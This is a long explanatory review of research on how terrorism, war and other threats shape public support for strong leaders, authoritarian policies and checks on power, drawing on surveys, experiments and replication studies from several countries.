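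Leaders can influence these emotions too. *Applying Sociological Theories of Emotions to the Study of Mass Politics* (2020) uses American surveys from 2001 to 2003 to argue that rallies come from emotional reactions to leaders who promise to restore the nation's honor through military action. By this account, hurt pride and hope of recovering lost status matter as much as anger at the enemy.

### Anxiety on the left, anger on the right

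In *Emotional Responses to the Charlie Hebdo Attacks* (2018), the political scientists Pavlos Vasilopoulos, George Marcus and Martial Foucault followed the same French people from before to after the January 2015 attacks. They measured support for authoritarian policies, a reaction closer to accepting limits on liberties.

Left-wing respondents who felt anxious moved toward authoritarian policies, but anxious right-wing respondents did not. Anger strengthened authoritarian preferences only on the right. This suggests that right-wing respondents still had room to increase their support, so a high starting level does not explain why the anxious ones didn't move.

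This may not conflict with the American survey, in which anxiety had no clear effect on views about civil liberties, because an effect confined to one side of politics would be small in an average over the whole public. The French study also tracked changes in the same people, while Huddy and colleagues compared different people at one time. Neither study randomly assigned emotions, so people who became anxious may have differed from the rest in other ways.

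The political scientists Bethany Albertson and Shana Gadarian also give anxiety a larger role. In *Anxiety in Democratic Life*, they conclude from research on public health, immigration, terrorism and climate change that anxiety can increase trust in government during a crisis and raise support for protective policies, some of which may be undemocratic.

### Reminders of death

Terror management theory offers a different reason to seek protection, one that does not require people to feel afraid. According to the theory, which draws on the work of the anthropologist Ernest Becker, people know they will die and manage the resulting anxiety by believing in something that will outlast them, such as a nation or a religion. A reminder of death should strengthen that belief. People first push the thought of death away, and once it has left their conscious attention, they defend their culture and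 the leaders who represent it.

In *Deliver Us From Evil*, Landau, Solomon and colleagues (2004) tested whether thinking about death increased support for George W. Bush. In October 2003, 97 students wrote about either their own death or watching television. After a short delay, they read an essay praising Bush and his policies on terrorism and Iraq. Support averaged 4.16 out of 5 among those who had written about death and 2.09 among those who had written about television.

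Another experiment tested whether reminders of the September 11 attacks brought death to mind. About a month after the attacks, 46 students watched a screen on which "911", "WTC" or a local area code flashed too briefly to notice. They then completed word fragments such as COFF_ _, which could become "coffee" or "coffin". Students shown "911" or "WTC" produced more words about death than those shown the area code. In a third experiment, with 74 students, writing about the attacks increased support for Bush about as much as writing about death did.

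The last experiment took place in May 2004, during Bush's re-election campaign. Among 157 students, those who had written about intense pain preferred the Democratic candidate, John Kerry, and those who had written about death preferred Bush. Reported mood did not explain the results, which fits the theory's claim that the process is unconscious. Landau and colleagues doubt that the students were rallying against a common enemy, because none of those who wrote about death mentioned terrorism or war.

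The effects are suspiciously large. In the 2003 experiment, a brief writing exercise accounted for 55% of the variation in support for Bush, more than everything else combined, including the students' politics. Godefroidt's average link between terrorism and rallying accounts for less than 1% of the variation. In a related experiment with invented candidates, a reminder of death increased votes for the charismatic one by almost 800%, according to the Association for Psychological Science.

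Larger replications have mostly failed. In *Many Labs 4*, Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019) repeated a classic 1994 experiment on whether thoughts of death make people defend their own culture, using 2,220 participants across 21 laboratories. They wanted to know whether help from the original researchers makes a replication more likely to succeed, but they couldn't tell because the effect did not appear with or without that help. The combined estimate was 0.07 standard deviations, indistinguishable from zero, while a review of earlier studies had put the average effect at 0.82.

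Three psychologists, including Tom Pyszczynski, one of the theory's founders, objected that the project had not followed its preregistered plan and might therefore have missed a real effect. Julia Haaf and colleagues then repeated the analysis under many different assumptions, including various rules for which laboratories to count. In *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, they report that most versions gave evidence against the effect.

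Bjørn Sætrevik and Hallgeir Sjåstad tested whether reminders of death increase patriotism, which is closer to rallying. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports their preregistered experiments with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans, neither of which reproduced the effect. According to the Replication Index blog, published studies of terror management theory contain hardly any results in the wrong direction. Small studies of a modest effect should produce some by chance, so their near absence points to publication bias.

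In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife and colleagues (2025) found support for part of the theory. Across 22 laboratories and 3,447 participants, reminders of death made thoughts of death come to mind more easily. But the effect was strongest without a delay, which does not fit well with the idea that people first suppress such thoughts. None of these projects repeated the Bush experiments, but they do cast doubt on the assumption those experiments depend on, that thinking about death leads people to defend their nation.

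### Losing control and leaning on the state

According to compensatory control theory, people find a random world hard to bear, and when they feel powerless over their own lives, they take comfort in believing that something else, such as God or a government, can control events.

In two experiments in *God and the government* (Kay, Gaucher and colleagues, 2008), people who felt less control expressed more belief in a controlling God. In another, they defended their political system more strongly. Across 67 countries, people who felt less control over their lives were also more in favor of government control. But in the survey data the cause could run the other way, because people who expect the state to look after things may feel less in charge of their own lives.

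*Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2019) repeated the first experiment on God with 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States. The original had only about nine people in each group. Kay co-authored the replication. Participants recalled an event they either had or lacked control over, then answered questions about God. Recalling a lack of control did not increase belief in a controlling God in either country. Americans who generally felt less control believed more in such a God, a pattern that did not appear among the Dutch.

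The wider literature is more favorable to the theory. A review of 55 experiments found an average correlation of 0.24 between threats to control and various ways of looking for order, though a later correction for errors and unpublished studies reduced it to 0.19. Gibbs, Kim and colleagues (2023) argue that culture affects whether people experience a loss of control as a threat. That might explain some of the inconsistent results, but it makes the theory harder to disprove.

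The experiment on the political system is more relevant to public demands on government, but it may not have been directly replicated. FORRT's *God and the government*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists only the failed replication of the experiment on belief in God. Religious beliefs are stable and hard to change in an experiment, so that failure does not show whether a loss of control would increase support for the state.

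### Which explanation fits which reaction

In the survey by Huddy and colleagues, the most anxious Americans approved of Bush somewhat less than others did. They should have approved of him the most if people had rallied to him because they were frightened and wanted a protector. Terror management theorists could reply that the fear is unconscious, but their case would then depend on experiments like those that larger studies have failed to reproduce. Anger therefore better explains rallies and the desire to punish an attacker, although fear can also increase support for retaliation when people expect that retaliating will prevent another attack.

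The desire for protection explains better than anger why people accept limits on liberties. In the United States, support for surveillance rose with perceived threat, and in France, anxiety moved left-wing people toward policies they would normally resist. Anger, however, did move people on the right.

Compensatory control is the theory most relevant to centralized authority, but its support comes mainly from correlations and small experiments. The evidence on decisions without debate is even more indirect, because Wayne asked about retaliation and concessions, and Landau and colleagues asked about support for leaders. Huddy and colleagues cite research in which anxious people looked for more information, so anxious people might want more discussion before a decision. Angry people tend to be surer who is at fault and might see less need for discussion. If so, anger would threaten slow deliberation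 more than anxiety would, but this is a guess from appraisal theory that would need its own experiment.

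## Who becomes more authoritarian under threat

After the Charlie Hebdo attack, anxiety moved people on the French left toward authoritarian policies but had no such effect on the right. Political scientists have disagreed since the 1990s about whether this pattern is typical. Some think a threat mainly hardens the views of people who already lean toward authority, while others think it mainly changes the views of people who normally resist authority.

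National totals can't show who becomes more authoritarian under threat. Cassario and Brandt (2024), in *Testing Theories of Threat, Individual Difference, and Ideology*, mention an old finding that conservative churches gain more converts during economic downturns. The converts could be strict people who became stricter or easygoing people who changed their minds, and the count would be the same either way. Feldman and Stenner (1997), in *Perceived Threat and Authoritarianism*, used data on individuals instead. This approach requires a measure of people's authoritarian leanings that doesn't change when they feel threatened.

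### Questions about raising children

The usual measure of the authoritarian predisposition is a set of four questions about which of two qualities is more important for a child to have: independence or respect for elders, curiosity or good manners, self-reliance or obedience, and being considerate or being well behaved. People who choose respect, manners, obedience and good behavior score highest, but most people score somewhere in the middle. Researchers often call people at the low end libertarians, but many of these people don't want a minimal state, so "low scorers" and "high scorers" are clearer names.

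Older scales included more directly political questions, such as whether the country needs a strong leader to crush troublemakers. People who agree will probably also support harsh policing, but that explains very little because the two opinions are nearly the same. Answers can also change with events. Winter, Riordan and colleagues (2023) note in *Experimentally induced changes in authoritarian submission as a response to threat* that the willingness to submit to authority, one part of authoritarianism, fluctuated with the threat of COVID-19. A high score on these older scales could therefore reflect recent fear rather than a lifelong authoritarian disposition.

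Answers about children are steadier. The British Election Study asked members of its panel the four questions three times between April 2016 and May 2017. During that period, Britain voted to leave the European Union and an attacker killed people outside Parliament. The average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.43, then 0.44, then 0.45, and individuals' scores correlated at 0.74 to 0.76 between rounds.

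### Polarization or convergence

The dispute is about one term in an equation:

attitude = a + b₁ × predisposition + b₂ × threat + b₃ × (predisposition × threat)

Here the attitude might be support for giving the president emergency powers. The term a is support among the lowest scorers in calm times, and b₁ is how much higher support is among the highest scorers in calm times. The term b₂ is how much a threat changes support among the lowest scorers, and b₃ is the additional change among the highest scorers. A threat widens the gap between the two groups if b₃ is positive and narrows it if b₃ is negative.

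Feldman and Stenner expect b₃ to be positive. In their theory, high scorers want the group to hold together and are disturbed by normative threat, such as leaders who seem unworthy of trust or widespread public disagreement. They may seem no more intolerant than anyone else until they perceive this threat, which activates the predisposition and leads them to demand conformity and punishment. Low scorers don't mind disagreement, so under the same threat they stay as they were or become more tolerant. Stenner, who developed the theory in her 2005 book *The Authoritarian Dynamic*, uses this to explain intolerance that seems to appear suddenly.

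In *Threat and Authoritarianism*, a chapter of their 2009 book on American politics, the political scientists Marc Hetherington and Jonathan Weiler ask whether threat pushes high and low scorers apart or brings them closer together. They expect b₃ to be negative. They argue that high scorers are on guard even in quiet times, so an attack changes little for them, while low scorers suddenly see the world as high scorers always have. Hetherington and Suhay tested this in *Authoritarianism, Threat, and Americans' Support for the War on Terror* (2011), using two national surveys from the years after the September 11 attacks. They found that low scorers who felt threatened by terrorism became more hawkish, while high scorers who felt threatened did not.

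The sign of b₃ can decide whether a measure gets majority support. Suppose 70% of people in a country are low scorers and 30% are high scorers. In calm times, 30% of low scorers and 60% of high scorers want to let the president act for a year without asking the legislature. A threat then raises support by 20 points in one group or the other.

| | Low scorers | High scorers | Whole country |
|---|---|---|---|
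| Calm (a = 30, b₁ = 30) | 30% | 60% | 39% |
| Threat, polarization (b₂ = 0, b₃ = +20) | 30% | 80% | 45% |
| Threat, convergence (b₂ = +20, b₃ = −20) | 50% | 60% | 53% |

The measure still fails under polarization, and the gap between the groups grows from 30 points to 50. It passes under convergence, and most of its supporters are low scorers, who would usually be the most likely to oppose it. In a country where 70% are high scorers, polarization produces 65% support, compared with 57% under convergence. If the country is evenly divided, support rises from 45% to 55% in both cases, so an ordinary poll could not show which had occurred.

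### A bombing in the middle of an election

Both sides might be right if they have been studying different kinds of threat. Hetherington and Suhay studied terrorism, which is mainly a physical threat, while Feldman and Stenner focused on normative threats. *What Are You Afraid of?* (Stevens and Banducci, 2022) argues that physical threat changes people who score low on authoritarianism, normative threat changes those who score high, and one event can do both.

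They tested this on the bombing of the Manchester Arena on May 22, 2017, which killed 22 people less than three weeks before a British general election. The British Election Study was interviewing a different random group of about 1,000 panel members every day of the campaign, so the people interviewed after the attack should have resembled those interviewed before it. Of 34,464 interviews, 48% took place after the bombing. Just over 4,000 of the people interviewed had also answered the questions about children roughly six months earlier.

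Stevens and Banducci counted people as perceiving a terrorist threat if they named terrorism or a related security issue as the country's most important issue. The share who did so rose from 12% before the bombing to 33% after it. They measured normative threat with Stenner's index, which averages the distance on a left-right scale between where people put themselves and where they put the two main parties and their leaders. The idea is that people who feel far from everyone likely to govern them have little faith in established authority.

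Before the bombing, high scorers were more likely than low scorers to name terrorism, and the gap more than doubled afterward. The bombing also increased normative threat, but only among high scorers. The next table shows how people's views differed between high and low perceived threat, on 0-to-100 scales where higher numbers are more conservative.

| View | Terrorist threat: low scorers | Terrorist threat: high scorers | Normative threat: low scorers | Normative threat: high scorers |
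|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own position on the left-right scale | +5 | +1 | −11 | +9 |
| Theresa May would make the best prime minister | +7 | 0 | −19 | +4 |
| Feels more British than European | +10 | +1 | −5 | +13 |
| Controlling immigration matters more than trade with the EU | +18 | +10 | −3 | +7 |
| Britain should keep its nuclear submarines | +9 | −1 | −12 | +5 |

Terrorist threat brought high and low scorers closer together, as Hetherington and his co-authors expect, and normative threat moved them further apart, as Feldman and Stenner expect. High scorers became more conservative when they perceived normative threat, so they were not already at the top of the scale, and a lack of room to become more conservative does not explain the first result.

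The evidence for normative threat is weaker than it appears in the table, because the index depends on a person's own political position. Suppose everyone places Labour at 2 and the Conservatives at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. A voter at 5 is three points from both, while voters at 0 and 10 are five points away on average. People with extreme views therefore count as more threatened. If low scorers with extreme views are mostly on the left and high scorers with extreme views mostly on the right, the groups will seem to move apart even if nobody feels threatened. This can't be the whole explanation, because Stevens and Banducci got similar results with other measures, including dissatisfaction with British democracy.

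The bombing was a surprise, but worry about it was not randomly assigned, so the links between worry and political views are still correlations. The estimated overall effects were also small. Through its effect on both kinds of perceived threat, the bombing made low scorers about 1.6 points more likely to prefer May as prime minister and high scorers 0.5 points more likely. On immigration, high scorers moved more, by 5.9 points compared with 3.7 for low scorers. Once Stevens and Banducci controlled for perceived threat, people interviewed after the bombing were less likely to prefer May than those interviewed before it. Labour was gaining ground during the campaign, which may have outweighed any benefit to May from the attack.

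How politicians react may determine which kind of threat people perceive. After the September 11 attacks, members of both American parties sang "God Bless America" together on the steps of the Capitol. Stevens and Banducci think such unity reassured high scorers, leaving only the physical threat, which moved low scorers. In Britain, the Labour leader Jeremy Corbyn linked the Manchester attack to foreign policy and police cuts, and newspapers attacked him over past contacts with the Irish Republican Army. The quarrel gave high scorers a reason to react too. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only two countries, and the attacks differed enormously in scale.

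Stevens and Banducci tested the idea again in *The authoritarian dynamic and Brexit*, using the same national panel to compare two perceived threats. One was that immigrants would harm the economy or British culture, and the other was that the main parties were divided and would fail to reduce immigration. The first was more strongly linked to support for Brexit among low scorers, and the second among high scorers. But losing a job to an immigrant is not a physical danger like a bomb, and a threat to British culture sounds close to normative threat. To fit this case, Stevens and Banducci describe what moves low scorers more broadly, as a threat to personal autonomy. The theory is harder to prove wrong if its categories can be redefined for each case.

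The COVID-19 pandemic also fits only partly. Infection is a physical danger, and in some countries low scorers were more willing to support restrictions. But high scorers often played the danger down, even though they are supposed to be always on guard. In contrast, Pizarro, Cakal and colleagues (2024) found in *Sociopolitical consequences of COVID-19 in the Americas, Europe, and Asia* that people who saw more risk from the virus were more likely to want stronger leadership and martial law, especially if they were more authoritarian.

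### Evidence from many countries

Most of this research comes from the United States and Britain, and it often measures conservatism, which is different from support for centralized authority. A person can want tight borders and nuclear submarines and still insist that parliament approve everything the government does.

*Authoritarianism and Threat in 59 Nations* (2026), by the psychologist Lucian Gideon Conway III, addresses the question more directly. Conway used the World Values Survey, which records what people in dozens of countries think of different ways of governing. An earlier paper, *Is the myth of left-wing authoritarianism itself a myth?*, lists three items from that survey: "having a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections", letting experts rather than the government decide what is best for the country, and army rule.

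*Fear predicts authoritarian attitudes across cultures, with conservatives most affected* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Conway combined more than 20 questions about danger into one index. The questions covered going without food or medicine, neighborhood crime, police interference, voter intimidation, and worries about war, terrorism and unemployment. Among 84,677 people, those who reported more threat were more supportive of autocratic government in every region of the world. The link held after Conway adjusted for age, sex, education, income and political views. It appeared on both the left and the right, but was stronger on the right and in Western countries.

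With so many respondents, even a very weak link would be statistically significant, so the consistency of the result is more impressive than its significance. Combining the three forms of government also hides differences in why people support them. Someone who wants experts to decide may be looking for careful study, while someone who wants army rule probably isn't. The index covers only what *Authoritarianism Beyond Disposition*, a 2021 literature review, calls realistic threats, meaning dangers to wealth or physical safety. It leaves out symbolic threats to norms and values, which overlap with normative threat. Conway's results therefore don't show which side is right about b₃.

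Brandt, Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues (2020) used the same survey in *The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat* and got a much less consistent result. They compared six kinds of threat with five political beliefs among 60,378 people in 56 countries. Of the 30 possible associations, six linked threat to right-wing beliefs, nine linked it to left-wing beliefs, and 15 were indistinguishable from zero.

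People's political views varied with the kind of threat. People worried about war and terrorism tended to be more conservative on cultural questions, and people who had gone without food, medicine or income tended to want more equal incomes. Those who reported racism or police interference in their neighborhoods were more liberal on cultural questions. Brandt and colleagues think people adopt whatever beliefs seem likely to help them deal with the particular danger they face.

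The link between threat and ideology also varied by country. The Americans most worried about war and terrorism placed themselves 13 points further right on a 100-point scale than the least worried, while in Kazakhstan the most worried were 10 points further left. For the other five threats, the link in the United States was small and leaned left. Brandt and colleagues tried to explain the differences between countries with 26 national characteristics, including corruption, inequality and a communist past. Only 45 of their 780 tests were statistically significant, and those followed no clear pattern.

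The two studies conflict less than they appear to. A worker afraid of unemployment may want the state to provide more, and a shopkeeper afraid of burglars may want it to punish more. They would disagree on most political questions, but both might think a leader unhindered by parliament would deliver what they want. If so, left-right position is a poor guide to whether threatened people want power concentrated. But Conway's evidence for the second half of that explanation has a problem with cause and effect.

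### Which comes first

Both World Values Survey studies compare people who each answered only once, so perceived threat may result from people's political views rather than cause them. In the Manchester data, for example, high scorers were more likely to name terrorism as the top issue even before the bombing.

A third factor could also produce both. In a city where the police take bribes, gangs run the streets and parliament does nothing, residents have good reason to feel unsafe and to think little of parliament, but their low opinion of parliament need not come from feeling unsafe. Conway's index makes this problem worse by including voter intimidation and biased media. People who think elections are rigged may see little to lose and so support a leader who ignores elections, whether or not they are afraid.

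One way around these problems is to follow the same people as conditions change. Cassario and Brandt did this with 11,189 people in the Netherlands, who answered up to 14 rounds of a survey between 2007 and 2023. They compared the answers with national rates of unemployment, immigration and homicide, and with the arrival of COVID-19. If threat makes people conservative, the same person should move right when conditions get worse. They found little sign of this in the Dutch data or in surveys of 9,040 Americans.

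They also found little sign that personality determined who reacted, although some theories predict stronger reactions from people who are less open to new experiences or more conscientious. These traits are not the authoritarian predisposition, so the result doesn't test b₃ directly. The study also measured actual conditions instead of perceived threat. The Dutch homicide rate can rise without most people noticing, in which case they wouldn't react to it.

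Experiments show the direction of causation more clearly. *Democratic and Authoritarian Government Preferences in Times of Crisis* (2024) reports three studies in which a total of 1,021 participants considered hypothetical threats to their society. Under threat, people rated representative and participatory government lower and were relatively more favorable to less democratic alternatives. Threats from abroad had a larger effect than threats from within. Participants also thought a just process was less important in times of crisis.

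This is the most relevant evidence so far for a public deciding whether to keep deliberating, because it concerns how people want decisions made. However, people face no consequences in an imagined crisis, and they may be describing how they think a country in crisis ought to behave. During the real war with Iran, most Americans told CNN that the president should need approval from Congress for further military action.

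### Do some people's bodies react more?

For a while, physiology seemed to explain why some people are always on guard. In 2008, the political scientist Douglas Oxley and colleagues showed 46 people in Nebraska frightening pictures, such as a spider on a person's face, and measured small changes in their sweating. Those who reacted most tended to favor military spending, the death penalty and warrantless searches, and to oppose immigration. *Being of one mind* notes that many scholars took results like this as strong evidence that psychological needs shape political attitudes.

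In *Conservatives and liberals have similar physiological responses to threats*, Bakker, Schumacher and colleagues (2020) repeated that study, which they had admired, after reactions to threatening pictures didn't match people's politics in their own laboratories in Amsterdam and Philadelphia. They asked Oxley's team for the original pictures, announced their plan in advance, and followed the original procedure as closely as they could. They recruited 202 people, more than four times as many as in Nebraska, and found no link between sweating and conservatism.

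In *The psychophysiology of political ideology*, Osmundsen, Hendry and colleagues ran two larger replications, in Denmark and the United States, and reanalyzed all the published studies. They too found little support for the claim. They argue this is because skin measurements mostly pick up shifts of attention unrelated to ideology. For example, a person may sweat slightly more at a picture of a spider simply because it is more interesting than the previous picture.

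Dong, Lucifora and colleagues (2025), in *Fight, Flight, or Vote Right?*, are more favorable to the idea that conservatism is linked to sensitivity to threat. They reviewed 19 studies, using measures that ranged from sweat to brain scans, and counted 11 that supported the link. But such a count gives an experiment on 46 people the same weight as a survey of thousands, and Dong and colleagues describe the link as modest. They also note that greater sweating was associated with some conservative views in Osmundsen's American sample, but not in the Danish one.

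Self-reported feelings predicted social conservatism better. In both of Osmundsen's samples, people who reported stronger negative reactions to the threatening pictures tended to be more socially conservative. This link may not be reliable either. Dong and colleagues describe a later project that found a weak link in its first study and practically none in a larger second one. Arceneaux, Bakker and colleagues have since reviewed and reanalyzed the wider evidence, and doubt that conservatives are much more sensitive to threat than liberals.

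## Wanting a strong leader and fewer checks

People can want a forceful leader without wanting to free that leader from parliament, courts or elections. Winston Churchill was a forceful war leader, and he still had to win two confidence votes in the House of Commons in 1942. The survey question Conway used, about a strong leader who needn't bother with parliament, combines the two wishes. Most experiments on threat and leadership test only the wish for a forceful leader.

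Psychologists distinguish two ways of rising to the top of a group. Dominant people get their way through force, intimidation and the threat of punishment, while prestigious people attract followers through expertise and generosity. According to the conflict hypothesis, people want a more dominant leader when their group is in conflict with another.

### Choosing a face to lead a country at war

The broadest test comes from Laustsen, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-cultural evidence that intergroup conflict heightens preferences for dominant leaders*. They showed 5,008 people in 25 countries ten pairs of faces and asked which face in each pair should lead the country. Each pair showed the same person, altered by computer to look more dominant in one version and less dominant in the other. Before choosing, people were randomly assigned to imagine that their country was at war, that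 it was at peace with friendly neighbors, or only that there was an election.

People chose the dominant face 54% of the time after imagining war, 46% after imagining only an election, and 42% after imagining peace. The gap between war and peace was statistically significant in 19 countries and in the same direction but not significant in four others. It did not appear in Nigeria or Russia. When participants rated the traits they wanted in a leader, imagining war instead of peace raised the desire for dominance by 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, lowered the desire for warmth by 0.03, and had no clear effect on the desire for competence.

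The effect was consistent but modest. People who imagined a war still chose the softer face 46% of the time. Most participants were students or volunteers, and the researchers did not preregister their analysis. Imagining war had a slightly larger effect on people who scored low on right-wing authoritarianism, which fits the view that danger mostly influences people who are not already inclined toward authority.

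Earlier studies had similar results. In experiments for their 2009 book *Democracy at Risk*, the political scientists Jennifer Merolla and Elizabeth Zechmeister showed some people news about terrorism and others more reassuring news. Those who saw the terrorism news gave more weight to leadership when judging candidates and saw George W. Bush as a stronger leader. But Bush was the incumbent, so this could have been a small rally effect rather than a general preference for dominant people.

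In a 2017 paper, Lasse Laustsen and Michael Bang Petersen examined preferences for dominant leaders in countries including Poland and Ukraine. Earlier work of this kind mainly found that dominant leaders appealed to people who saw society as a contest between groups. In the 25-country study, seeing the world as dangerous mattered more. The most authoritarian participants were 14 points more likely than the least authoritarian to choose a dominant face. The gap between those most and least in favor of group hierarchy was 9 points. Researchers therefore agree more about whether conflict makes dominant leaders appealing than about which people prefer them.

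### Why a group in conflict might want a dominant leader

The usual explanation is that fighting requires cooperation, but each individual does better by leaving the fighting to others. Suppose ten villagers expect a raid. Each villager who stands guard spends 3 units of effort and makes each of the ten safer by 1 unit. If everyone stands guard, each villager gains 10 and spends 3, a net gain of 7. But a villager who stays in bed while the other nine stand guard gains 9 without any effort. All ten can work this out, so nobody stands guard and the raiders meet no resistance.

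A leader can solve the problem by taking more than 2 units from anyone who stays in bed, because shirking then brings in less than 7. The leader can also coordinate the guards, for instance by deciding who watches which gate. Laustsen and colleagues cite experiments in which dominant leaders made small groups more cooperative by threatening to punish people who didn't contribute. On this view, humans evolved to prefer such leaders in times of conflict because groups that followed them survived more often.

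A second explanation is that a dominant leader frightens or hurts the enemy. Both explanations can be true, but only punishing shirkers requires power over the group's own members.

Neither explanation requires a leader without checks. The village council could vote for the same fine and let people appeal it, much as modern parliaments pass conscription laws. Some societies also limited dominant leaders to certain times. The Navajo, for example, had different leaders for war and peace. Laustsen and colleagues add that there is little evidence that dominant leaders are effective in modern wars, so the preference for them may be left over from quick fights between small bands.

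### Ukrainians in the first weeks of the invasion

Experiments on wartime leadership preferences usually ask people living in peace to imagine a war. In *What traits do citizens value in leaders during war?*, Laustsen, Mazepus and colleagues (2025) did the reverse. They surveyed 1,081 Ukrainians aged 18 to 55 in cities of at least 50,000 people between March 9 and 12, 2022, about two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion. One random group described the leader they would choose right then, during the war, and the other described the leader they would choose if peace had returned.

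| Trait, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Average rating with the war in mind | Difference from people imagining peace |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| Warmth | 0.70 | −0.04 |
| Dominance | 0.53 | +0.03 |

The war increased the desire for dominance in a leader, as the conflict hypothesis predicts, but only by about 3 points out of 100. People still wanted dominance much less than competence and warmth while Russian troops were near Kyiv. When the people who had imagined peace answered again in April with the war in mind, their desire for dominance was about 5 points higher and their desire for warmth about 6 points lower.

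People who became angrier or more hostile between the two interviews wanted a more dominant leader, while changes in fear made no difference. This is more consistent with wanting a leader who will hurt the enemy than with wanting a protector. But angrier people also wanted more warmth and competence in a leader, so anger may simply have made them more demanding.

President Volodymyr Zelenskyy does not fit the hypothesis neatly. According to *War and the Preference for a Strong Leader*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), dominance was not his top trait, yet he was very popular after the invasion. Ukrainians may have wanted a leader who was dominant enough rather than as dominant as possible.

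The phrase "strong leader" is also a problem in polls, because Ukrainians who say their country needs one may mean a capable leader. In the 25-country study, people who wanted a strong leader also tended to want a dominant and tough-minded one, so the researchers counted strength as part of dominance. But in Ukraine, people who wanted a strong leader tended to want a competent and trustworthy one.

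### A leader who can ignore parliament

Kakkar and Sivanathan (2017), in *When the appeal of a dominant leader trumps a prestige leader*, came closer to measuring a desire for fewer checks, although the threat they studied was economic. In two American studies, they matched people's zip codes with local rates of poverty, unemployment and empty housing. On the day of the final 2016 presidential debate, people in worse-off areas were more likely to prefer Donald Trump to Hillary Clinton, even after adjustment for their income and political views. A separate group had rated Trump as more dominant than Clinton.

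People in those areas were also more likely to want neither candidate, which seems to reflect general discontent as much as a preference for dominance. The second study avoided this problem by asking 1,403 Americans what kind of leader they wanted for their town or city. Those in worse-off areas wanted a leader with more dominance and less prestige.

Kakkar and Sivanathan's third study used the World Values Survey question about a strong leader who can ignore parliament and elections. Among 138,323 people in 69 countries, support for such a leader was higher where unemployment was rising, but the link was tiny, at 0.01 points on a four-point scale for each unit of the unemployment measure. Kakkar and Sivanathan attribute the link to compensatory control, but in their analysis, feelings of powerlessness accounted for only about a fiftieth of it (0.0002 points).

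They expect war and terrorism to have similar effects, because both also threaten a group's control over its future. Their worldwide evidence is too weak to give this expectation much support. As with Conway's results, other national troubles such as corruption could also explain the link.

### Americans and presidents who act alone

Americans seem to begin with some resistance to concentrated power. In three national survey experiments, reported in *The Public Cost of Unilateral Action* (2018), the political scientists Andrew Reeves and Jon Rogowski described presidents who had achieved a policy either by acting alone or through a law passed by Congress. Respondents thought less of the presidents who acted alone and of what they achieved.

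The penalty was greatest among people who supported the president's goal. Opponents probably disapproved whichever route the president took, so their approval had less room to fall. Some people therefore care how a decision is made even when they like the result.

Two other political scientists, Dino Christenson and Douglas Kriner, are more skeptical. In five survey experiments published in 2017, they found that Americans judged unilateral action mainly by whether it suited their party and policy preferences, and did not instinctively defend checks and balances. The two sets of results are compatible if people mildly dislike unilateral action but partisan loyalty can easily outweigh that dislike.

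These experiments show that someone who badly wants a policy may still not want the president to impose it. To produce demand for centralized authority, a threat would have to overcome that reluctance as well as make the policy popular. Neither team's main comparison was between dangerous and calm conditions, so the experiments don't show how a threat would affect the reluctance.

### A rally toward democracy in six countries

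A foreign threat can also make people value the system they think is under attack. *A Rally for Democracy?* (2025) uses Pew surveys from Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom that began ten days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Its unexpected-event design compares 648 people interviewed before the invasion with 7,095 interviewed afterward.

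Favorability toward Russia fell by about half a point on a four-point scale. Confidence in Western leaders rose, and it rose more when the analysis left out people's views of their own leader. Unlike in an ordinary rally, where people support their own country's leader, they also rallied to the leaders of other democracies, who had no power over them. They attached more importance to voting, too.

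The question about voting is the most relevant to checks on power, and the surveys included few others like it. Someone can admire a foreign president, consider voting important, and still want courts at home to stop interfering. The later interviews continued into May, so they reflect months of war news and political speeches as well as the initial shock. Germans and Japanese made up a larger share of the early sample than of the later one, but the analysis accounted for this by comparing people within each country.

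After the invasion, satisfaction with one's own democracy became more closely linked to favoring the United States and NATO, and to disliking Russia and China. The threat may have strengthened the commitment of people who were already content with democracy without winning over those who were not. Even so, a theory that danger simply makes people want less democracy would not predict this result. The enemy's form of government seems to matter, because it gives people a reason to associate unchecked power with the other side.

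### Ukrainian opinion through the war

Ukraine is a harder test because the danger is at home and has lasted for years. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS) has repeatedly asked Ukrainians whether a strong leader or a democratic system is more important. Ukrinform's *Nearly 60% of Ukrainians think democratic system more important to their country* reports the results of three surveys.

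| Date | Strong leader | Democratic system | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | 54% | 31% | What matters in general |
| July 2022 | 58% | 27% | What matters "now" |
| December 2023 | 32% | 59% | What matters to citizens |

Most Ukrainians already preferred a strong leader before the full-scale invasion. Five months into it, the share was only four points higher, even though the question had been reworded to stress the present emergency. The word "now" alone could explain that rise. After nearly two years of war, most preferred the other option, a shift far larger than sampling error or a small change in wording could plausibly explain.

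A separate survey series by the Razumkov Centre, a Ukrainian research institute, suggests that attachment to democracy rose much earlier. Its *Socio-political orientations of Ukrainian citizens* (2023) reports that between 2010 and 2021, 48% to 56% of Ukrainians considered democracy the most desirable system, and 18% to 24% preferred an authoritarian regime. By the fall of 2022, around the time when most people told KIIS that a strong leader mattered more for now, support for democracy had risen to 68% and support for an authoritarian regime had fallen to 11.5%.

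Support for democracy has since slipped but remains above its prewar level. According to the Razumkov Centre's *We have no other way out, except for the Victory* (2026), 73% of respondents considered democracy the most desirable system in May 2023, and 66% did in early 2026. In the later poll, 13% thought authoritarian rule could sometimes be better, down from 24% in June 2021.

When people in the same 2026 poll rated several political systems separately, 62% said it would be good to have a strong leader independent of parliament and elections, which seems to contradict the results above. A third said the same of military rule, up from 12% in 2017. Yet 90% called democracy good, both overall and among those who liked the idea of an unchecked leader, so support for such a leader was almost unrelated to support for democracy.

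Mykhailo Mishchenko of the Razumkov Centre thinks Ukrainians see a strong wartime leader as a way to protect democracy, not replace it. But more than half of Ukrainians may have approved of both democracy and a strong leader simply because they were asked to rate each separately. When KIIS asked people to choose between the two in December 2023, only 32% chose the leader. This seems to reflect the difference between accepting a strong leader and demanding one, although the polls were more than two years apart, so opinion may also have changed.

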